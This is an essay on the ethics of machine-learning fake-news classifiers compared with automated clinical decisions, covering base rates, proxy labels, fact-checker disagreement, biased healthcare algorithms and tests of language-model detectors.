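# The ethics of using machine learning to label news as fake, compared with automated decisions in healthcare

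## What news classifiers and clinical algorithms decide

Fake news is false or misleading content presented as news. It is a kind of misinformation, which is any false or misleading information. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads knowingly. Social media companies, fact-checking organisations and university researchers have built programs to detect fake news automatically, because fact-checking by hand is slow and the platforms carry far more posts than people could read. *Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) notes that Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 election season, and Twitter labelled 300,000.

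Most of these programs are classifiers, which assign an item to a category, usually by way of a score. The item can be a news article, an X-ray or a patient's medical record. Hospitals and insurers use the same family of techniques to help decide who is ill, who is treated first and who gets which care. In both fields, a program makes a judgement from incomplete evidence, an institution acts on it, and somebody may be harmed if the judgement is wrong. Medicine has had longer to work out rules for that situation. Whether those rules apply to news depends a good deal on what each system decides.

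### One article

Suppose a small local website reports that the town's hospital concealed several deaths from a contaminated drug, and a reader shares the article on a social network. The network's classifier takes as input the post and whatever the company knows about it. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) listed some of the signals then in use in the United States, none of which would be evidence about the drug: whether the page sharing the post had spread a lot of false news before, whether the comments contained phrases of disbelief, and whether users had marked the post as false.

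The classifier computes a score from these signals. It learned how to weigh them from past posts that were already labeled, and engineers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth. Facebook said openly that its score estimated how likely a third-party fact-checker was to call the post false. The fact-checker's verdict is a proxy label, meaning it records something easy to measure in place of what the designer cares about. The verdict is a decent guide to whether a post is false, but it can be wrong, and much of the dispute over labels starts with that possibility.

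A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system acts, and chooses the action. Say the hospital article scores 0.83 and the threshold is 0.80. Outside the United States, according to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company may temporarily show the post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Fact-checkers then review it, sometimes by calling sources or consulting public data, and rate its accuracy. If they rate it false, Meta may keep limiting its reach. Under Meta's *Our approach to misinformation*, the company removes content only in limited cases, such as when it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interference with voting. Removing content or accounts is called hard moderation, while soft moderation means warning about content, showing it to fewer people or cutting its advertising income.

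So the article can lose readers because of a prediction about a verdict that no one has yet reached. If the story is true, some people in the town hear about the drug later than they should have.

In the United States, Meta has wound down its fact-checking partnership and relies on Community Notes, a programme in which users write the corrections. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* found that only 3.0% of the Instagram posts fact-checked by the news agency AFP's US bureau since April 2025 carried a corrective note. A platform that stops using professional fact-checkers also loses a source of the labels used to train classifiers like Facebook's.

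### One patient

A clinic might photograph the retina of a man with diabetes to check for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the eye that can lead to blindness. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) lists detecting the condition among the tasks on which deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, had shown promise. The input is the photograph, and the ground truth is the grading that eye doctors gave to earlier photographs. If the score passes the threshold, the clinic refers him to a specialist. Otherwise, he returns for his next routine screening.

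Both systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a genuine article labelled fake, or a healthy patient flagged as ill. A false negative is a fake article passed as genuine, or a missed illness. Sensitivity is the share of fake (or ill) cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of genuine (or healthy) cases that it does not flag.

Neither figure tells the man how likely he is to be ill once the system has flagged him. For that he needs the base rate, the share of all cases that are ill before any test, and from it he can work out the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged:

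positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A hypothetical example shows how much the base rate matters. If a clinical algorithm has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, it flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so half the flagged patients are healthy. If a news classifier has the same sensitivity and specificity, and 10 of every 1,000 articles are fake, it flags 9 fake articles and 99 genuine ones, so 11 out of 12 flags are wrong. The developer could truthfully advertise 90% accuracy in both cases. A clinic can identify its false positives with a second examination before treating anyone, but a platform that demotes articles before reviewing them will already have made genuine ones less visible.

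### What a news classifier judges, and from what evidence

The phrase "fake news detection" covers programs that judge quite different things. Some judge single claims, a job that Neumann and colleagues divide into three tasks: spotting claims worth checking, retrieving evidence about them, and predicting a verdict. Even a single claim can be hard to judge. *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout* (Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami, 2025) gives the example of a celebrity who says that turmeric cures COVID-19. A system that checks only whether the celebrity said it will pass the item, even though the claim about turmeric is false.

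Other programs score a whole article, which may contain both true and false claims. Others rate the news outlet. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs*, Mujahid, Azizov and colleagues (2025) used large language models, programs trained on very large bodies of text, to apply the criteria professional fact-checkers use to judge an outlet's factuality and political bias. The advantage of an outlet rating is that it is available before anyone has checked today's story. But it applies to everything the outlet publishes, so the hospital article may get a low rating even if it is the best article on a poor website. Classifiers are also used to detect fake accounts. Facebook claimed 1.8 billion actions against such accounts between July and September 2021, according to Neumann and colleagues. These classifiers assess whether an account is what it pretends to be, and because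 a fake account can post true things, detecting one does not show that its posts are false.

News classifiers also differ in method, and the oldest methods rely on writing style. *FactGuard* (2025) describes early systems that counted keywords, grammatical errors, capital letters and punctuation marks, and later ones that used pretrained language models such as BERT to detect subtler patterns. Style is a poor guide to truth and is becoming less reliable. *SARC* (2025) observes that modern editorial practice and AI-written text make true and fake news harder to tell apart by style, and *Ahead of the Spread* (2026) notes that a language model can rewrite a fake story to disguise it. Relying on style can also cause true messages to be labelled fake. Lange and Lechterman (2021), in *Combating disinformation with AI*, warn that a system may treat some communities' ways of writing as the norm for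 truth-telling and misclassify messages from marginalised groups who write differently.

A second group of methods classifies a story by who shares it, how it spreads, and what people say in the comments. This evidence is harder to fake by rewriting the story, but it exists only after the story has spread. *Ahead of the Spread* describes using a language model, often playing a range of personas, to generate realistic comments for the classifier when real ones are scarce. This may well help early detection, but it would also mean that a publisher's story is labeled partly on the basis of comments no real reader wrote.

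Evidence retrieval comes closest to what a fact-checker does. The system searches for documents relevant to a claim, and a large language model now usually compares the claim with them. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) examines how well such models verify claims from memory alone, and whether their accuracy depends on the length of the material they are given and the position of the relevant evidence within it. Earlier research had found that models made worse use of information in the middle of a long text. Retrieval has a different problem with the hospital story. If the website really is the first to report the news, the system has nothing yet to retrieve and cannot easily distinguish a true report from a fabrication.

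### What clinical systems decide

Diagnosis is the best-known use of AI in medicine, and its most popular area is imaging, including images of retinas, skin cancers and breast cancers. Sparrow and Hatherley cautioned in 2019 that few of the promising results had been clinically validated, since it is easier to match doctors on a well-labelled dataset than on a ward. Healthcare institutions also partly automate other decisions.

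Triage systems rank patients by urgency. Programs that use data from intensive-care monitors to predict how a patient's condition will develop serve a similar purpose. Other programs select patients for extra care, such as regular calls from a nurse, when the service cannot provide it to every candidate. Prescribing software may check a proposed drug against the patient's other medicines or recommend a treatment, as IBM's Watson tried to do by searching the medical literature.

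Sparrow and Hatherley pointed out that the better a health insurer can predict costs, the more finely it can sort its customers, until people with complex conditions are pooled only with one another and cannot afford the premiums. In managed care, where one organisation both pays for treatment and controls access to it, they expected AI systems to determine "who gets access to what care, when, and for how long". They cited reporting from 2018 that this had already begun.

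This variety matters because people who compare fake-news detection to medicine usually have diagnosis in mind. A news classifier does resemble a diagnostic test in that it addresses a question that is at least partly factual. But its social position looks more like that of the insurer's system, because a large organisation with its own interests runs it on people who did not ask to be assessed, and the result determines what they can reach.

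### Four principles, and several patients

Medical ethics offers a common vocabulary for judging such decisions. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out its best-known form in their 1979 textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which has four principles:

- Autonomy: respect the decisions that capable people make about their own lives and bodies, which in practice means asking for their informed consent.
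- Beneficence: act for the patient's good.
- Non-maleficence: do not inflict harm, or at any rate none that the expected benefit fails to justify.
- Justice: distribute benefits, burdens and scarce resources fairly.

It is unclear who counts as the patient when an algorithm labels news. Neumann and colleagues argue that the usual frameworks of algorithmic fairness assume one person per decision, such as a job applicant, whereas a piece of information involves several people. They build on a theory of informational justice by the philosopher Kay Mathiesen. In the hospital case, the website is the source and has a claim to take part in public discussion on equal terms. The hospital and its doctors are the subjects, with a claim not to suffer undeserved damage to their reputations. The townspeople are the seekers, with a claim to a fair share of good information. Neumann and colleagues add a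 fourth group, the sources of evidence. For example, a nurse may report that the story is accurate, and the system may unfairly discount her word.

A decision about the article can help some people and harm others. Demoting it protects the doctors if it is false but fails the townspeople if it is true. By contrast, a physician weighing a drug's side effects against its benefits is mostly considering harms and benefits to the same patient.

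### How far others have taken the comparison

Ethical work on fake-news detection began late. In *Ethical Considerations in Data-Driven Fake News Detection*, Deepak P (2021) presented a study of the subject as the first of its kind, in a field that had treated detection as just another data problem. Neumann and colleagues list medical diagnosis, hiring and policing as areas where researchers had already studied algorithmic bias. Horne, Nevo and Smith complained more directly in 2023 that critiques familiar from medical AI had hardly been applied to news. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Automated Fake News Detection* (2024) reports that they examined the mistakes detection tools make and found problems with bias and with generalising to new material.

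Aïmeur and colleagues repeat the complaint in 2025, and they too give medicine little more than a clause. The contrasts they work through are with weather forecasts and ice-cream recommendations, where a mistake leaves someone with an unneeded umbrella or the wrong flavour. Those examples show that errors about news are more than trivial. Medicine would have been the harder and more useful test, since errors there are also serious and institutions deploy the systems anyway.

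Aïmeur and colleagues propose a general framework, Socially Responsible AI, which they take from Cheng, Varshney and Liu (2021). The original is a pyramid with four tiers. Functional responsibility, at the base, requires that the system does its task. Above it are legal responsibility, which requires that the system complies with the law, and ethical responsibility, which requires that it meets moral expectations such as fairness and transparency. Philanthropic responsibility, at the top, requires that it contributes to society. Aïmeur and colleagues imagine a detector with over 95% accuracy that meets the first requirement but none of the others. Its developers trained it on copyrighted material without permission and collected user data without consent, it is biased against non-Western outlets, and the authorities in some regions use it to suppress protest. For fake news they therefore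 turn the pyramid upside down, so that designers start from the benefit to society and let it govern everything else.

The example makes a fair case for asking early whether a detector is worth having, but the paper's other reason for doing so is weaker. It says detectors already perform so well that "technical capability is no longer the primary issue", yet it also warns that models only a few months old can become ineffective and that current systems struggle against changing tactics. A detector that fails in use serves no social purpose, so failure at the functional tier should generally rule a detector out, wherever that tier sits in the diagram. The example treats consent as a matter of privacy law concerning user data, whereas in medicine the first question is whether the person agreed to the procedure at all.

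Cabitza, Ciucci and colleagues (2022) discuss both fields in *Responsible AI in Healthcare* without quite comparing them. In the half of the article on clinical decision support, they want systems that can abstain when a precise answer is impossible or too risky. In the half on online health misinformation, they prefer to rank information by degrees of genuineness rather than block whatever falls below a threshold. Both positions reflect much the same instinct about uncertainty, which two groups of researchers seem to have reached separately.

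### Four differences to test

The two cases differ most obviously in consent. The man at the eye clinic agreed to the photograph and can refuse the referral. The website at most accepted a platform's terms of use, and its readers may never learn that a score has changed what they see. But medicine falls short of its own standard of consent. Sparrow and Hatherley note that researchers have not always handled consent to the use of patients' data well, and an insurer's system makes decisions without the patient's consent.

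The benefits are also divided differently. The man risks a wrong result, but he may also keep his sight. With news, a false positive mostly harms the publisher, while correct flags mostly benefit readers and the platform's reputation. Insurance is again the closer medical parallel.

Diagnoses and news labels also differ in how easily people can later check whether they were right. A specialist can examine the eye, and untreated disease tends to become apparent. Some news is just as easy to check, and the hospital's records would probably show whether the story about the drug was true. According to Lange and Lechterman, checking is harder when a claim has no verifiable data, the topic depends on judgement, experts disagree, or the facts are still changing. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many experts first rejected calls for face masks and later reversed their position, so a classifier trained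 on the early consensus would have flagged what became official advice. The difference is one of degree, since Cabitza and colleagues point out that a single medical case can also have several correct interpretations.

People who make fake news change their methods to escape detection, and Aïmeur and colleagues add that language models now help them imitate the style of credible outlets. The result is distribution shift, a difference between the data a classifier was built on and the data it is used on. Clinics face distribution shift too, for instance when a new machine gives slightly different readings from the old one. But a diseased retina does not change in response to the algorithm, so a hospital that recalibrates for the new machine can expect the correction to last.

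## Deciding what counts as fake and who supplies the labels

The builder of a news classifier has to decide what the labels in its training data mean. The story about the hospital's contaminated drug could be labeled "false", "misleading", "unverified" or "published by an unreliable website". Justifying "false" requires finding out what happened at the hospital, while "published by an unreliable website" requires only a list of websites. Builders tend to use the labels they have the resources to obtain, and many call the result fake-news detection whichever label they used.

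### The dispute over the term

The philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote argued in *Stop Talking about Fake News!* (2019) that academics and journalists should stop using the term "fake news". People apply it to fabrications, satire, slanted reporting and stories they merely dislike, so in his view it has no settled meaning. He also thought it unnecessary, since English already has words such as "lie", "false" and "misleading". Politicians use it to discredit reporting that embarrasses them, so anyone who adopts it as a serious term makes that use seem somewhat more respectable.

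Jessica Pepp, Eliot Michaelson and Rachel Sterken replied in *Why We Should Keep Talking about Fake News* (2022) that people can disagree about which stories are fake news without the term being meaningless. In an earlier paper, they had defined fake news as the wide spread of stories that people treat as products of standard journalism when no such journalism produced them. Because this definition depends on how a story was produced rather than whether it is true, it would include an invented story that turned out to be accurate but exclude a careful newspaper's mistake.

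The reply seems right that the term can have a meaning. But fact-checkers' verdicts could not be used to train a classifier based on this definition, because they concern truth, and ratings of journalistic practice could not be used to train one that treats fake news as false stories. The term does little harm as a name for the general problem, but a label in a dataset or on a post is safer if it states what somebody found, for example that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rated a claim false.

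### Claims, articles and outlets

*Yesterday's News* (2024) groups misinformation datasets by whether the label applies to a claim, an article or a publisher. Claim labels usually come from professional fact-checkers, who research one statement at a time. These labels are the best researched and the scarcest. Errors typically arise when a dataset builder applies them to something larger. One dataset of 23,000 items labels a whole article by PolitiFact's rating of a claim in it, but the article may be right about everything else, or may quote the claim to rebut it.

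Labelling articles directly avoids this problem but is expensive. Kevin Aslett and colleagues, in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed verdicts on popular articles within a day or two of publication. They paid each professional fact-checker $10 an article and usually had five assess each one. At that price, labelling 51,000 articles would cost about $2.5 million. A cheaper method is to create fake articles. For one small dataset, crowd workers made minimal edits to verified articles to make them false. The dataset's builders can then be fairly sure of the labels, but the classifier may learn to recognise the crowd workers' edits, which may not resemble what real fabricators write.

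Labeling articles by outlet takes the least work. One of the listed datasets contains 51,000 articles, each labeled with its publisher's rating from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. The typical error is to mislabel a true article from a poorly rated site or a false one from a well-rated site.

Researchers still use outlet labels. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of the social network X, labels posts by the websites they link to, a method that covers only about 2.2% of the records. It defends this choice by arguing that outlet ratings, unlike verdicts on claims, already exist when the network first recommends a post. But the early availability of an outlet's rating does not show that it is a good guide to the post.

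Expensive labels can be poor too. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) collected 75 datasets and assessed 45 of them, most of which contained examples that were ambiguous or impossible to judge. For example, no one can judge "the mayor has raised taxes again" without knowing the town and the date. A dataset may still label the sentence true or false, and the classifier will learn from that label.

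### Agreement among fact-checkers

Fact-checking organisations rarely contradict each other on claims that both have chosen to check. If they often did, their verdicts would make a poor ground truth. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared some 22,000 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and 2022. PolitiFact had also checked 749 of the Snopes claims, and the two organisations gave the same rating to 521 of them, or 69.6%.

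The researchers then read the other 228 and explained all but one. In 98 cases the rating systems differed, since Snopes has categories such as "scam" and "miscaptioned" that PolitiFact lacks. In others the two organisations had focused on different parts of a claim. For example, Snopes rated it false that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay rise in 2022, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because salaries had not changed but lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.

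A reader of both articles about the pay rise learns the same facts from each, but a classifier trained only on the ratings is not given those facts. For someone building a classifier, the relevant figure is therefore closer to the raw 70% agreement than to one contradiction in 749. Merging "mostly false" with "false" and "mostly true" with "true" raises agreement only to 74.2%.

Fact-checkers seem to disagree most about partly true claims. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements during his first presidency with those of *The Washington Post* in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*. The two outlets' deceptiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The *Post* almost always gave its harshest rating to statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", PolitiFact's worst category. For statements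 PolitiFact rated half true, the *Post*'s ratings looked random.

Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether statements were false. That result is weaker than it sounds, because the newspaper's database listed only false and misleading statements, so it could not include any that PolitiFact rated false and the newspaper considered true. The opposite disagreement could be checked for 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true, and the newspaper had listed one of them as false or misleading.

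Agreement falls further on the articles that a platform needs to judge. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles supplied by Facebook, selected partly because the company's models predicted that they were misleading or because they were spreading widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article and classified it as true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same category for 49.3% of the articles, and each chose a different one for 8.7%. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.38. Their numerical ratings of accuracy had a correlation of 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56 for political ones. Aslett and colleagues found a similar kappa, 0.42, among their own fact-checkers.

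The most likely reason for the gap is how claims are selected. PolitiFact looks for statements that contain a verifiable fact, whereas a platform's queue contains whatever people share. Fact-checking organisations also choose different things to check. Only 6.4% of Snopes's claims had a match at PolitiFact, and of 100 PolitiFact checks that Markowitz and colleagues picked at random, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21. All of these organisations concentrate on suspicious claims. In Lee and colleagues' data, 10.95% of PolitiFact's checks ended in "true" or "mostly true", compared with 28.65% at Snopes. Training data built from such verdicts therefore contains very little ordinary, accurate news.

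Ordinary readers could supply labels instead. Allen and colleagues showed the headlines and opening lines of the same 207 articles to 1,128 Americans and averaged the ratings of politically balanced groups. When at least 22 readers rated each article and could see the publisher's name, the group average had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, slightly higher than the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. The comparison slightly favors the crowd, because averages are less erratic than individual ratings. But the method is cheap and harder to accuse of political bias. It would help less with the hospital story, because readers can't tell from a headline what was in the drug.

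### Agreement among outlet ratings

Services that rate whole outlets agree rather better. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compared an independently compiled list with the scores of NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites. It sorted 1,677 outlets into trustworthy and untrustworthy and found agreement of 0.84 on a scale similar to kappa.

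Raters who agree on which outlets are better can still disagree on which ones are bad. NewsGuard treats a score below 0.60 (on a scale from 0 to 1) as a failure to meet basic standards. Lin and colleagues applied that cut-off to two of the other sets and classed 80% of the outlets in one as low quality, but only 29% in the other. Much of the difference arises because the first set contains 60 mostly poor outlets and the second contains 283 mostly good ones. Individual outlets can also get very different scores. The American website Common Dreams received 0.03 from a group of fact-checkers and 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check.

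Raters may also agree because they all measure something other than truth. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, NewsGuard's key criteria include editorial practices and transparency, so small partisan sites that lack them get lower scores. A small local website with no published corrections policy might score badly for the same reason.

### How one team built its labels

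Technical papers rarely explain how developers turned such verdicts into training data. *Addressing contingency in algorithmic (mis)information classification* (Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues, 2023) gives an unusually frank account. Two social scientists met regularly for about eight months with two data scientists who were building a misinformation classifier, and all four wrote up the decisions together.

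The dataset had roughly 13,000 claims in 41 languages, with verdicts from 115 fact-checking organisations. Each organisation used its own vocabulary, but the classifier needed two categories, so the data scientists first trained another program to sort the verdicts into "factual", "misinformation" and "other". They counted "half true" as misinformation. They threw out the "other" group, which held inconclusive verdicts such as "not sure", and kept only claims on which the verdicts were unanimous.

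About 95% of the remaining claims were misinformation. The team decided not to add articles from trusted news outlets to balance the two categories. Those articles would have come from a different source, and the classifier might have learned to recognise the source instead of the falsehood.

Each decision was sensible, though another team could reasonably have decided otherwise. Together, the decisions remove doubt from the data. "Half true", the rating on which *The Washington Post* and PolitiFact differed most, is now labelled misinformation. A platform that uses the classifier will apply it to disputed and unsettled claims, but it was trained on none and has no category for them. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues do not claim that their project is typical, but any team that combines verdicts from many organisations will have to make most of the same choices.

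### Expert labels in a hospital

Medical labels come from people with long training and, usually, better evidence, but they can fail in much the same way. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really 'True'?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) observed managers at a major American hospital evaluating five machine-learning tools for diagnostic radiology. All five had high reported accuracy, measured by their developers against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them in practice.

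The managers looked for an explanation and began to question the labels. Lebovitz and colleagues distinguish the answers experts give ("know-what") from how they reach those answers and cope with doubt ("know-how"). A radiologist who is unsure about a shadow on a scan can look up last year's scan, read the patient's history or ask a colleague, but the label records only the final answer. A tool trained on such labels learns to give answers but not when to be unsure or what to do about it, and the accuracy test cannot reveal this gap because it uses the same labels.

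This example covers one hospital and tools that are several years old. Newer systems can consider a patient's history along with the image. But the problem with testing remains. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty* that comparisons between AI systems and experts still typically ignore uncertainty in the experts' answers.

That uncertainty can be large. In *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Joann Elmore and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose breast tissue on microscope slides and compared their answers with the consensus of three experts. The pathologists matched the consensus in about 75% of readings overall, with 96% agreement for invasive cancer but only 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal without being cancerous. Like fact-checkers, pathologists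 agree much less on intermediate cases than on extreme ones.

Fact-checkers also have know-how, such as waiting when their sources conflict, but a classifier given only the label "false" can't learn it. The hospital study suggests that an easy improvement would be to keep each fact-checker's verdict and reasons instead of merging the verdicts into one label. The classifier could then distinguish a three-to-two split from a unanimous verdict, and learn to send articles like those that divided the fact-checkers to a person.

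### When the label measures something else

Disagreement among experts is visible in the data, but a proxy label can be perfectly consistent and still measure the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, provides the best-known medical example.

American health systems use commercial software to find patients with complex needs who would benefit from extra help. The software in this study gave each patient a risk score and automatically marked those in the top 3% as candidates for a special care programme. It did not use race as an input. The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score and found that the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients.

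The program's developers had trained it to predict healthcare costs as a proxy for need, since sick people generally cost more to treat and insurers already record every bill. But Black patients in the United States have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on equally ill White patients. The program therefore predicted spending well but underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

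Checking the program's predictions against actual costs would not have exposed this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had records of the patients' illnesses to compare with the costs.

Horne, Nevo and Smith argue that news classifiers make a similar substitution when they use an outlet's reliability as a proxy for an article's truth. Testing this argument also requires verdicts on the content itself, which the *Monant Medical Misinformation Dataset* (2022) provides for health news. Its software matched articles to claims that fact-checkers had already judged and determined whether each article supported or contradicted the claim. An article that supported a false claim was labelled "false" for that claim.

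In articles from unreliable sources, 22% of these labels were false and 17% true, compared with 17% false and 20% true in articles from reliable sources. Nearly all the rest were unknown. Excluding the unknowns, 56% of the labels from unreliable sources were false, against 46% from reliable ones. A classifier that flagged everything from an unreliable source would do barely better than flagging at random, because it would catch about 78% of the false cases but also flag about 70% of the true ones.

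These figures probably make outlet labels look worse than they are on ordinary news. The dataset includes only claims that somebody thought worth checking, so it leaves out most of a good newspaper's routine reporting, and the software will also have made mistakes. But the articles that Aslett and colleagues used also suggest that outlet labels are often wrong about individual stories. In their first experiment, participants gave 2,782 ratings to true articles from low-quality sites and 2,275 to false or misleading articles from any site. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so true stories probably outnumbered false ones among the low-quality sites' most popular articles.

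Horne, Nevo and Smith's comparison therefore holds up reasonably well. In both cases the builder used a measure that was already available, and the errors fall on an identifiable group, Black patients whose illnesses had cost little in one case and poorly rated outlets whose stories are accurate in the other. The evidence of harm is much stronger in the medical case, where researchers could count the patients who missed out. Outlet ratings are a weak basis for demoting a single article, but they remain useful for estimating how much low-quality news circulates across millions of posts, where individual errors matter less.

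### Waiting for better evidence

The later evidence that doctors use to check a diagnosis, such as a biopsy or the course of the disease, can also be wrong. The breast-tissue slides were themselves biopsies, and treatment can hide what an untreated disease would have done. Still, a developer who has biopsy results can label scans using evidence other than another radiologist's opinion of the same image.

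News has some comparable checks, such as court findings, official records, admissions and retractions. An inquest might settle the story about the contaminated drug within a year or two. Like biopsies, these checks are selective. Doctors seldom take tissue from a patient whose scan looked clear, and nobody investigates most of the articles that a classifier passes, so false negatives are harder to find than false positives in both fields. Many disputed stories will never have such evidence. A court can establish whether patients died, but probably not whether a headline about the deaths was misleading.

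A classifier may not be updated when better evidence arrives. PolitiFact withdrew an early verdict on the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, but a classifier trained on that verdict would keep applying it until someone updated the data. Developers can reduce this problem by dating every label, rechecking a sample after a year, and counting how many verdicts have changed.

The platform's decision can also affect whether the evidence appears. If the platform demotes the hospital story, fewer relatives of the dead patients will read it and ask for the records, and the inquest that would have corrected the label may never take place.

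## Testing accuracy and unequal errors outside the laboratory

Developers usually measure a classifier's accuracy by training it on part of a dataset, say 80% of the labelled articles, and testing it on the rest. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its training articles. But the test articles come from the same websites and the same months, and the same people labelled them. Any feature that separates fake from genuine articles in the training set will also separate them in the test set, even if it has nothing to do with truth.

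In ISOT, a widely used dataset of about 45,000 articles, all the genuine articles come from the news agency Reuters, and the fake ones come from assorted websites that PolitiFact or Wikipedia had flagged as unreliable. A program can therefore score very well by learning to recognise a Reuters headline. Iceland (2023), in *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, trained twelve models on ISOT and four other datasets, using only headlines or single statements. Four of the six language models, all of them small by today's standards, got 99.9% of ISOT right. On a dataset of short political statements rated by PolitiFact, the best model got 69.7% right.

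Iceland then tested each model on the datasets it had not learned from. Most of the language models' scores fell to around 50, about the same as guessing. Some simpler programs did better, including one type that combined 50 rules, each based on a single word such as "video". But two of the test datasets were 75% and 66% genuine, most of their headlines contained none of the 50 words, and the programs seem to have labelled headlines true by default. A program that does this can get a respectable score on mostly genuine datasets while detecting very little fake news.

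### Three models and 140,000 later articles

In a more realistic test, Horne, Nevo and Smith trained three models on 381,000 articles to separate reliable from unreliable news, then ran them on more than 140,000 articles published later. Before that test, the models had reached validation accuracies of 90%, 76% and 73%. A buyer who saw only those figures would pick the first model and expect it to be wrong about one article in ten.

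The models gave different answers on some of the later articles. Two models that are right about 90% and 73% of the same articles must give opposite answers on at least 17% of them. The verdict on a publisher's story can therefore depend on which model the platform chose.

"Unreliable" ratings were also spread unevenly between left and right, both in the labels and in the models' predictions. That alone doesn't show that the models were wrong, because unreliable news may be more common on one side.

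One of the models classified 73% of articles from The Root, an online magazine aimed at African American readers, as unreliable, although the outlet was labelled "reliable" in the data. The model may have been trained on few reliable outlets that covered the same subjects or wrote in the same voice, but the percentage alone doesn't establish the cause. Neumann and colleagues cite research that found a similar problem in hate speech detection, where classifiers wrongly labelled tweets in African American English as toxic at disproportionate rates.

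In the third result, the model classified 98.4% of CNN's articles on one topic as reliable, but only 55.2% when the topic changed. CNN's journalism can hardly have worsened that much between topics. More likely, the model had learned which words appeared in reliable articles during the training period, and articles on the new topic used different words. This is distribution shift without anyone trying to evade detection. It is also hard to avoid, because news classifiers have to classify reports of very recent events.

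The labels in this experiment applied to outlets, so some of the apparent mistakes may have been correct judgements about individual articles, though it would take a great many of those to account for apparent mistakes on 73% of a reliable magazine's output. The percentages are now mostly of historical interest, because developers can build on much stronger language models. But the test is easy to repeat, and a developer could start by running a current model on this month's news to get an idea of how it will perform on next month's.

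### What newer models catch

The best recent models are much better at spotting invented stories. Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, built a benchmark of 6,798 fake articles by having language models write news stories from claims that Snopes had checked. Some stories were built around a false claim, while others changed small details of a true claim or put it in a misleading context. Another model then polished the stories, for example by adding true facts or invented quotations from authorities. The table gives the share that four detectors recognised as fake. Ranges cover two methods of polishing.

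| Detector | Stories built on a false claim | True claims with small details changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 29% | 1–2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23–24% | 2–3% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025 version), medium reasoning | 88–89% | 46–52% |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview, medium thinking | 95% | 61–66% |

The models improved a great deal from one generation to the next. For stories that are false at the core, this partly supports the view of Aïmeur and colleagues that technical capability is no longer the main problem. The second column is less reassuring. If the website's account of the contaminated drug were true except that it reported five deaths instead of three, even the best of these detectors might well miss the change. OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since, which may miss fewer such changes.

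However, every article in the benchmark is fake, so a program that answered "fake" every time would score 100%. The figures therefore estimate sensitivity but not specificity, and part of the improvement could have come from newer models being more likely to label any article fake. A platform would have to test the same models on genuine articles before relying on them. Wang and colleagues also defined an article as fake by how they had produced it, so some of the "small details" may be too minor for a reasonable fact-checker to object to.

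Performance also varied by subject. The two strongest models did well on stories about AI and technology but significantly worse on COVID-19 and public health. GPT-5.1 was also relatively weak on local news, which can overlap with health news, as in a report about deaths in a town's hospital. The researchers suggest that health and local stories depend on regional context and specialist knowledge that are scarcer in the models' training data.

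These detectors had to rely on the text and on what they had learned in training. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues tested whether models do better when they can search for evidence. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already rated. The standard models did poorly, and extra reasoning barely helped. Web search brought only moderate gains, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were on the web. When the researchers supplied PolitiFact's summaries instead, the average score more than tripled.

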